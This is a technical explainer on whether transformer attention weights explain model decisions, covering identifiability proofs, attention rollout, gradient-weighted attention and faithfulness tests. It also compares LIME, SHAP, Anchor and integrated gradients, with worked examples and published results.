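A transformer layer updates the hidden state at each position in the text. Each head in the layer converts the state at position $j$ into a query, a key and a value vector $v_j$. It compares the query at position $i$ with all the keys to get weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which sum to 1 over $j$, and outputs the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, adds the result to the existing state at position $i$, and passes the sum through a feed-forward network. The next layer does the same with the new states.

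After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of its original word and that word's context, so a weight of 0.6 on the position of "terrible" in layer eight is not a weight on that word alone. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT. A position's original word contributed less with each layer but usually remained the largest single contributor, and most of the context came from nearby words. Labelling positions with their original words is therefore a fair approximation in early layers but becomes less accurate in later ones.

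Value vectors also differ in length, so a large weight on a short vector may add very little. The residual connection adds each position's previous state to the attention output without passing that state through attention, so the attention weights don't reflect its contribution.

### Different weights, identical output

Brunner and colleagues call an attention head's weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them. They prove that the weights are not identifiable when the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions.

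Suppose that a head's values for three words are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) then give the same output:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2 = 0 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + 0 \times 3$$

One heatmap would highlight the two outer words, and the other would highlight only the middle word. Different weights can still give the same output even though a softmax never produces an exact zero. Any weights of the form $(t,\ 1-2t,\ t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.5 give an output of 2, including (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

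The general proof compares the number of weights with the number of equations they must satisfy. A position has $n$ weights, one for each token. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes $d_v$ equations, where $d_v$ is the number of entries in a value vector, and making the weights sum to 1 adds another. If $n > d_v + 1$, the weights can move in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without changing the output. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. The three-word example has one such direction, $(1, -2, 1)$. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so a 512-token text has at least 447 of them.

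Jain and Wallace searched for different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Here the head's output is exactly the same, so nothing later in the network can change. The head still computed one particular set of weights, and if those were (0.5, 0, 0.5), the information came from the outer words. The proof shows only that part of an attention pattern may have no effect on the output, and a raw heatmap doesn't show which part that is.

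In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that Brunner and colleagues' proof ignores how a head produces its weights. A head computes its whole table of scores from queries and keys of limited size, which restricts the combinations of weights it can produce across positions. It may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights in the proof. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to weights that researchers insert by hand. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, though still not unique in general.

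Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two repairs. The first makes the keys smaller, which narrows the range of weights a head can produce. The second enlarges each value vector to the size of a full token embedding, 512 numbers instead of 64 in the standard design, and adds the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. The weights can then be unique for texts of up to 512 tokens. They report that greater identifiability did not harm performance on ten text-classification datasets. However, both repairs require training a new model, so they can't help explain a detector already in use.

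### Effective and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues' own remedy works on existing models. They subtract from the weights the part that has no effect on the head's output, and call what is left effective attention:

$$\alpha^{\perp} = \alpha - \mathrm{proj}_N(\alpha)$$

$N$ is the set of all changes to the weights that leave the output the same, and $\mathrm{proj}_N(\alpha)$ is the part of $\alpha$ that lies in $N$. In the three-word example, subtracting this part turns both (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) into about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43).

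In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as texts get longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks on the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment. Between layers 10 and 12, it peaks sharply on punctuation. Both peaks disappear in effective attention, so a raw heatmap of these layers would highlight tokens whose high weights did not affect the heads' output.

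The effective weights in the example add up to 0.86 rather than 1, and in other cases some are negative. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that such numbers are hard to interpret as shares of attention. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only changes that keep the total at 1. Both sets of weights in the example then become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Naim and Asher also offer a proof that efficient attention is never negative, but the proof is wrong. With the same values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

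Naim and Asher tested the method on models like those of 2019, with a single attention layer, not on full transformers. Efficient weights gave almost the same predictions as the original weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary closely matched the original network's predictions, the two networks' efficient weights were also close. Naim and Asher take this as evidence that the apparent conflict between the two heatmaps was mostly noise.

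They also report that efficient attention tends to be close to uniform, and a nearly uniform heatmap explains little. In the example, the method picks the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that add up to 1 and give an output of 2. This makes the answer unique, but there is no particular reason to think it shows which words the head used. Brunner and colleagues had considered this option and set it aside because they did not know how to interpret the result.

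### Weighting by value norms

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* addresses the differing lengths of value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length, or norm, of what each position actually adds to the average:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the vector the head computes from the state at position $j$. A position with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.08. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 scores 0.6, so it ranks higher despite its smaller weight.

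Vector norms describe a single head clearly better than raw attention weights do. But a norm doesn't capture direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out will both score highly. The score also doesn't depend on what later layers do with the result.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, deals with mixing and residual connections. It traces attention back through the layers to the original words. In its usual form, the first step is to average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, $A$. The second is to mix in the residual connection, and the third is to multiply the tables of all $L$ layers:

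$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each position passing on its own state.

Take a text of two words and a network of two layers that bases its decision on position 1. In the second layer, position 1 has weights of 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on position 2, so the raw weights suggest that the second word matters most. In the first layer, however, position 2 had weights of 0.8 on the first word and 0.2 on itself, while position 1 attended only to itself. After the residual step, position 2 consists of 0.4 of the first word and 0.6 of the second. Position 1 then takes 0.55 from itself and 0.45 from position 2:

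$$0.55 \times (1, 0) + 0.45 \times (0.4, 0.6) = (0.73, 0.27)$$

Rollout attributes 73% to the first word, the opposite of what the last layer's weights suggest.

Rollout assumes that layers combine token identities linearly according to the attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) states. Real layers also contain value vectors and feed-forward networks, and half of the information does not necessarily pass through the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as an approximation, not as a description of how the hidden states change.

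Rollout also does not depend on the output, so a text detector's rollout map would be the same whether someone asked why the text might be machine-written or human-written. *AtMan* (2023) compared an adapted version of rollout with its own method, which changes attention inside the model and measures the effect. On questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, which was designed for classifiers, not text generators. Precision against labelled answers is also at best indirect evidence of faithfulness.

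Rollout did better in an image test. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) blanked out parts of semiconductor wafer maps, starting with those that each explanation ranked highest, and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall. Rollout on a transformer scored 0.211, while a gradient-based method on three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. But RISE, which only masks random parts of the image and doesn't use the network's internals, scored about 0.1. The order of the networks also reversed when they blurred the regions instead of blanking them out.

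A related method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each word to the output. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so the method is impractical for large language models.

### Attention times gradient

None of these corrections can show that a word counted against the decision, because their scores are normally positive. Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score, as in one of Serrano and Smith's rankings, can give such words negative scores.

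For a classifier with one attention layer, the product has an exact meaning. The score before the final sigmoid is

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

The gradient of this score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $\theta \cdot h_t$, so the weight times the gradient equals the amount that position $t$ adds to the score. In the earlier two-word example, with hidden states of 1.0 and 0.9, weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\theta = 4$, the words add 3.6 and 0.36. If the second hidden state is −1.0 instead, the second word adds −0.4, so it now opposes the decision even though its attention weight is still 0.1.

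In a transformer, the products no longer add up to the score because later layers respond non-linearly. A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change in a weight, though it can still indicate the direction of the effect.

### Does the highlighted word support the decision?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often explanations get this direction wrong. For each input, they took the feature $x^*$ with the largest score $w(x^*)$, ignoring its sign. They removed that feature and measured the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

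$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the score is positive, removing the feature should lower the model's confidence. A violation occurs when $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

They ran nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and for three ways of combining it with the gradient, on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about pictures (VQA 2.0).

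| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention with only the gradient's sign | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention times the gradient's size, without its sign | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The feature that raw attention ranked highest worked against the decision in 28% to 40% of cases. Raw attention can only give positive scores, so it gave them to both "good service" and "horrible garbage" in a Yelp review that a model rated negative.

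Liu and colleagues emphasise that raw attention has no sign to show which way a word counted, but the table suggests that it often picks the wrong word too. Adding only the gradient's sign keeps the same word at the top and corrects its direction, which roughly halves the violations on Yelp. Using only the gradient's size leaves every score positive, so any improvement must come from putting a different word at the top. This also halves the violations on Yelp, and it helps more than the sign does on AG News.

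Weighting by value norms did about as badly as raw attention. Both did well on some standard faithfulness measures, but those measures average over many features and so can hide a mistake about the top one. Every method produced some violations, and almost all produced them at a higher rate when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models.

These results have some limits. The only transformers in the study answered questions about images, while the text models were recurrent or convolutional. None of the nine methods was a random baseline, so it is unclear how many violations choosing words at random would produce. Someone who reads a heatmap as showing which words mattered, whether for or against the decision, would also not count a violation as an error. But when a heatmap accompanies a verdict of "machine-written", most readers will probably assume that the highlighted words supported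 that verdict.

### Testing attention by intervention

An attention pattern can suggest a hypothesis about how a network works, and removing or replacing part of the network can test it. Kadem and Zheng review experiments that do this with whole attention heads. In 2019, Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and found that most contributed little to performance. This is a problem for heatmaps that average over heads, as rollout does, because they give heads that hardly matter the same weight as the others.

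Removing heads can also give a misleading picture of their importance. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant unless someone removes them together.

#### Detecting fake speech

In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) tested attention in a system that detects two kinds of fake speech, replayed recordings and synthetic voices. The system combines a large pretrained speech network with six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements, which attend to 13 layers of that network. This produces a 6-by-13 map of weights that seems to show which layers each group draws on.

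The average map was stable across samples of recordings. When Won resampled the recordings 200 times and recomputed the map, the rank correlation between maps was 0.99, and the highest weight was always in the same place. This is different from stability under small edits to one recording. Won then removed one layer at a time from the attention mechanism and measured how much the detector's error rate rose.

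For replayed speech, layers with more attention tended to matter more, with a rank correlation $\rho$ of 0.62 ($p = 0.03$). For synthetic speech, $\rho$ was −0.28 ($p = 0.35$), which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 13 layers, and the 95% interval for the 0.62 is very roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

A second experiment helps explain the difference. Removing the branch of hand-designed measurements raised the error rate for replayed speech from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. The final classifier also receives a plain average of the 13 layers that bypasses attention, and this was evidently enough for synthetic speech. The attention map for synthetic speech therefore described a part of the network that the detector did better without, and one can't tell this from a map that looks the same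 on every sample. Won's maps are also averages over many recordings, so even the positive result doesn't show that attention explains the decision on any one of them.

#### Following negative instructions

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examines why a language model sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received 2,500 prompts, such as a question about the capital of France with an instruction not to use the word "Paris". It used the forbidden word in 624 cases.

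The model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures and 92.6% of the successes, so this difference in attention does not seem to explain the failures. For prompts where the forbidden word was the model's strong first choice, attention to that word averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

Failures differed from successes instead in the last layer, where the feed-forward network pushed more strongly towards the forbidden word. Rana also replaced parts of the network's state with their values from a run without the instruction. Replacing the full state in the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 in successes, so the late layers carried the instruction's effect. Replacing a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

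Rana studied one model and averaged attention over heads, so individual heads might still differ between failures and successes. Even so, the comparison shows a common weakness in attention-based explanations. Anyone who looked only at the failures would have found the expected pattern in nine out of ten of them. The first version of the paper classified failures without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes.

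#### Controlling what attention passes on

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, added a learned gate to each attention-weighted value, which can reduce its contribution to as little as 5%. One task was to identify the passages that support the answer to a question in the HotpotQA dataset. The gates averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for irrelevant ones. Without the gates, attention had been passing on information from passages that did not help answer the question.

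The gates improved the ranking of supporting passages only slightly, from 0.9111 to 0.9141 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yu and Ha were trying to improve predictions, not test explanations. Their results fit the view that an attention weight measures how much a network reads from an item, which can differ from how much the item helps. The gates are also learned weights, so using them as explanations would require the same checks.

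### A legal model that still uses attention

The December 2025 model in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* avoids several of these problems by design. It explains each predicted law by showing the sentences with the highest attention weights. When it predicted that the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on discrimination applied, it picked out a sentence in which the applicant alleged that officers had repeatedly mentioned his Roma origin.

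The model converts each sentence into a vector separately, so each position still stands for one sentence. It has a single layer of attention over sentences, with three heads for each law. Each vector has 768 numbers and the model uses at most 150 sentences, so each head's output should normally determine its attention weights uniquely.

The paper reports the model's predictions both with the highlighted sentences removed and with only those sentences kept. On Indian court cases, removing them changed the prediction 43.0% of the time, and keeping only them preserved it 70.9% of the time. On European human rights cases, the figures were 12.2% and 90.2%. The highlighted sentences were therefore usually enough for the prediction but often not necessary, especially in the European cases. The paper's suggested explanation is that the European case descriptions are longer and repetitive.

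That explanation is reasonable, but the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen sentences. The European dataset has only ten possible laws, some much more common than others, so a few random sentences might also preserve many predictions. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the 90.2% is due to attention picking the right sentences.

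## How do LIME, SHAP and Anchor explain a decision, and why do they disagree?

LIME, SHAP and Anchor all test a model on altered copies of a text, but they disagree partly because they measure different things. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the text, SHAP divides the model's output among the words, and Anchor looks for a few words that are enough to determine the decision. The rest of the disagreement comes from random sampling and from settings such as what replaces a missing word.

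### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly for small changes to one input. LIME describes each altered copy of a text by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, which records the words that are still present. It then works in four steps:

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the text. For each copy, draw at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
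2. Run the model $f$ on every copy $z$.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original text $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that uses at most $K$ words.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words and zero otherwise. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero. The coefficients $w$ are the attribution scores. A negative score means that the word counted against the class.

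In one demonstration, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. It relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a shortcut that was visible in LIME's explanations but not in the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the text. LIME can measure how well its formula fits the altered copies, so users could see when the fit is poor.

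### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

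$F$ is the set of all the words, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the words in $S$ are known. If the words are added one at a time, the formula gives the change in expected output when word $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP scores are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with no words known. Second, a missing word scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall.

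Computing SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words. A sentence of 20 words has about a million subsets, and an essay of 300 words has about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most models also can't process a text with unknown words, so those words have to be filled in. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the output over texts that share the known words, but the usual approximation treats words as independent of one another. Words in real text depend on one another, so this approximation produces texts that nobody would write.

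Kernel SHAP avoids running every subset by sampling some of them and fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit recovers the Shapley values if a subset of $s$ words out of $M$ has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With ten words, each subset of one or nine words has a weight of 0.1, while each subset of five has about 0.0014. LIME's weights instead shrink as more words are removed. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choices heuristic because they don't generally produce Shapley values.

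#### The Partition Explainer

For text, the SHAP software also offers the Partition Explainer, which arranges the words in a hierarchy of groups. It first divides the output between the two halves of the text, then divides each half's share the same way, down to single words. While it compares two words in one group, it keeps every other group wholly present or absent.

This saves a lot of computation. In a balanced hierarchy of 256 words, each word has eight neighbouring groups that can be present or absent, which makes $2^8 = 256$ contexts per word. All 256 words together therefore need about $256^2$, or 65,000, runs instead of $2^{256}$. SHAP's documentation describes the exact running time as quadratic in the number of features and calls the results Owen values. A contributor on GitHub points out that, strictly speaking, they are Winter values, which extend Owen's method from one level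 of groups to several.

The grouping affects the scores. Suppose that any one of three words is enough for an output of 1. Ordinary Shapley values give each word 1/3. If the hierarchy pairs the first two words, the pair and the third word get 1/2 each, so the first two words get 1/4 each. The software also stops dividing groups when it reaches its limit on model runs, and leaves the credit on a whole group. SHAP's *Partition explainer* page describes this as suitable for text, where a group is a run of neighbouring words, but a highlighted phrase may then include words that didn't matter.

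### Anchor

LIME does not show how far its explanation applies. It may give "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in "This movie is not good" too. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, addressed this weakness by replacing the scores with a rule, such as "if the text contains *not* and *bad*, the model predicts positive".

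A rule $A$ is an anchor if the model's decision almost always stays the same when the words in the rule stay and the others change:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains the words in } A\big) \ge \tau$$

The original experiments used a threshold $\tau$ of 0.95. To make each altered text $z$, Anchor replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words with similar meanings more often. Coverage is the share of altered texts to which the rule applies, and Anchor searches for the rule with the highest coverage.

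Anchor starts from an empty rule and adds one word at a time. To save time, it estimates which candidate rules have the highest precision with a bandit algorithm, which takes more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage and extends them again. It accepts a rule only if the rule's precision meets the threshold at a set confidence level, 95% by default. In one example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a four-word rule explained the positive rating of a restaurant review with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

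In a study, 26 students predicted an income classifier's other decisions with 100% accuracy after seeing one anchor, but they answered in only 43% of cases. After one LIME explanation, they answered in 89% of cases with 68% accuracy. After a second explanation, accuracy was about equal (87% for Anchor and 90% for LIME).

Anchor's guarantee holds for the texts it generates, which may differ from the texts that people write. Near a decision boundary, the shortest valid rule may include almost the whole input. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts were unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reproduced their experiments on three tabular datasets and found conflicting anchors in all of them.

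### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients requires access to the network's gradients. A plain gradient can miss an important feature if the output has levelled off. For instance, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, although $x$ produced the whole rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore averaged the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x^0$ to the input $x$:

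$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x^0_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + t(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For text, the $x_i$ are the numbers in the word embeddings, and the baseline might be all zeros. Integrated gradients scores add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, as SHAP's do, but the two methods can still divide that total differently. For example, if $f$ returns the smaller of two numbers, then for the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second 0, while Shapley values give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

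### Two words, two models

The crude detectors described earlier, which check for the words "delve" (A) and "tapestry" (B), make a good test case. The first model gives a score of 1 if either word is present, and the second gives 1 only if both are. Otherwise the score is 0.

A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders of adding the words. In the first model, the word added first raises the score to 1 and the other adds nothing. In the second model, the word added first adds nothing and the other raises the score to 1. Each word therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both models.

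Leave-one-out, which deletes a single word from the full text, gives very different results. Deleting either word from the first model's text doesn't change the output because the other word remains, so both words score 0. Deleting either word from the second model's text lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both words score 1.

LIME's scores depend on the weight it gives each text. Suppose it fits a line with an intercept and gives the full text a weight of 1, each text with one word missing a weight of 0.5, and the text with neither word a weight of 0.1.

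| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | A 0, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
| LIME, with the weights above | A 0.2, B 0.2 | A 0.8, B 0.8 |
| Anchor | "A" or "B" | "A and B" |

With equal weights for all four texts, LIME would give 0.5 everywhere, like SHAP. As the weight of the text with neither word falls towards zero, LIME's scores approach those of leave-one-out.

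These results are all correct, but they measure different things. Shapley values divide credit for the output among the words, leave-one-out shows the effect of deleting one word, and Anchor shows which words are enough for the decision. A student who wants to know whether removing "delve" would clear an essay needs the leave-one-out result. SHAP's scores can't show this here because they are the same for both models.

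### Where arbitrary choices enter

#### Replacing a missing word

An explainer can delete a word, replace it with a mask token, set its embedding to zero or substitute another word. Deleting "not" from "This movie is not bad" leaves a clearly negative sentence, while a mask token in the same place leaves a gap that a language model might treat as "not", "really" or "so". Two analysts who choose different methods can therefore get different scores for "not" when explaining the same decision. Re-running the explainer may not reveal the problem, because each method may give the same score every time.

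#### Samples and seeds

The random seed determines which altered copies an explainer makes, so changing it can change the explanation. In the two-word example, A's true Shapley value is 0.5, and an estimate from 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.05. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. B has the same true value as A, so which of them ranks first is random.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant copies little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Long texts make the problem worse. If a text has 300 different words and LIME removes a random number of them, only about one copy in a hundred will be missing three words or fewer. With a small $\sigma$, the explanation then depends on very few copies,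 while a large $\sigma$ includes copies that hardly resemble the text.

#### The baseline

SHAP and integrated gradients measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline. In a linear model where a feature has a coefficient of 2 and a value of 3, both methods give the feature a score of 6 if its baseline is 0, a score of 0 if its baseline is 3, and a score of −4 if its baseline is 5. Changing only the baseline can therefore make the same feature appear to support the output, be irrelevant to it, or oppose it.

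### How much do explainers disagree in practice?

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP with one another and with attention. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values; Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. The comparison used 500 test texts from each of five datasets and was run on both a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

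The measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which Jain and Wallace had also used. Average agreement, excluding attention and pairs of methods that share an algorithm, was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. On average, two methods therefore put about 71% of word pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and about 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) also reports the full results, which depend a lot on the model and the task. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, while SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other.

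| Methods compared | SST-2, BiLSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly more (0.17 on average) than they agreed with one another (0.11). Low agreement with these methods is therefore weak evidence that attention is a poor explanation of a transformer's decisions.

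Some of the disagreement may not matter to a reader. In one film-review example, almost every method highlighted "technically" and the heatmaps looked alike, but the average $\tau$ was 0.01 because the methods ordered the remaining words differently. Such differences can't explain all the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues, cited by Neely and colleagues, compared only the highest-ranked features and still found considerable disagreement.

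#### Does disagreement prove that a method is unfaithful?

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. In the two-word example, Shapley values and leave-one-out gave different scores and both were correct. A ranking can describe one kind of dependence poorly and another accurately. Similarly, Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of quality because a model's behaviour may have several equally faithful summaries.

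The disagreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is harder to justify, because both are supposed to approximate the same Shapley values. A $\tau$ of 0.04 suggests that at least one of them is a poor approximation on DistilBERT, although words with values near zero, whose order is close to arbitrary, could account for part of the disagreement. Neely and colleagues conclude more cautiously that nobody should treat the two methods as interchangeable.

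Agreement between methods doesn't prove faithfulness either, since two methods can make the same mistake. The 2021 paper cites work by Camburu and colleagues showing that both LIME and SHAP can rank a word that contributes nothing as the most relevant. It recommends diagnostic tests instead. The 2022 paper also suggests having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

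### Saliency methods or attention?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that researchers who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose and score each part of the input by its importance to the output. They typically account for the whole path from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step.

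Bastings and Filippova find it odd that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Convenience doesn't justify using attention instead, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They have model developers in mind, and accept that attention could suit other users and purposes. Their argument mainly concerns methods that use the network's gradients or activations, or that erase words, and they leave out LIME because it requires more computation.

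This is a good reason to start with saliency methods, but a method designed to measure the right quantity can still measure it badly. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that erasing a word may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange, not because the word was important. They also note that a list of scores shows little about how words work together. In the two-word example, SHAP gives the same scores whether either word is enough or both are necessary. Neely and colleagues also cite image experiments in which Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked features and retrained the model. Gradient-based rankings did no better than random ones in this test.

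### Theoretical limits

Better approximations can't remove every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients share. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

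An explainer is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

They proved that such scores can be useless for predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. For example, a credit model with income as its only feature might give an applicant a 0.7 probability of approval, and 0.2 at the baseline income. Completeness forces income's score to be 0.5, the difference between the two, whether a slightly higher income would raise the probability or lower it.

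In general, let a user guess from the scores which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling with a feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct guesses for the two behaviours, each in the worst case. For any way of guessing,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. The theorem requires a sufficiently rich class of models, a condition that typical neural networks meet.

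Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to see whether the worst case was typical. They tested whether someone could use a feature's score to tell if the output was sensitive to that feature, and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image tests scored individual pixels, which people seldom want to know about.

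The theorem covers features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly apply to words, which are either present or absent. But the two-word example leads to a similar conclusion for words. SHAP gives both models the same scores, so no one can tell from the scores whether deleting A would change the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. One can delete a word and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. Broader questions require more runs. In their example, detecting sensitivity to small changes in ten features with over 90% reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs.

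*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. Even for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features makes accurate scores for individual features impossible. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together, which seems natural for text, where the meaning of "not bad" comes from the whole phrase.

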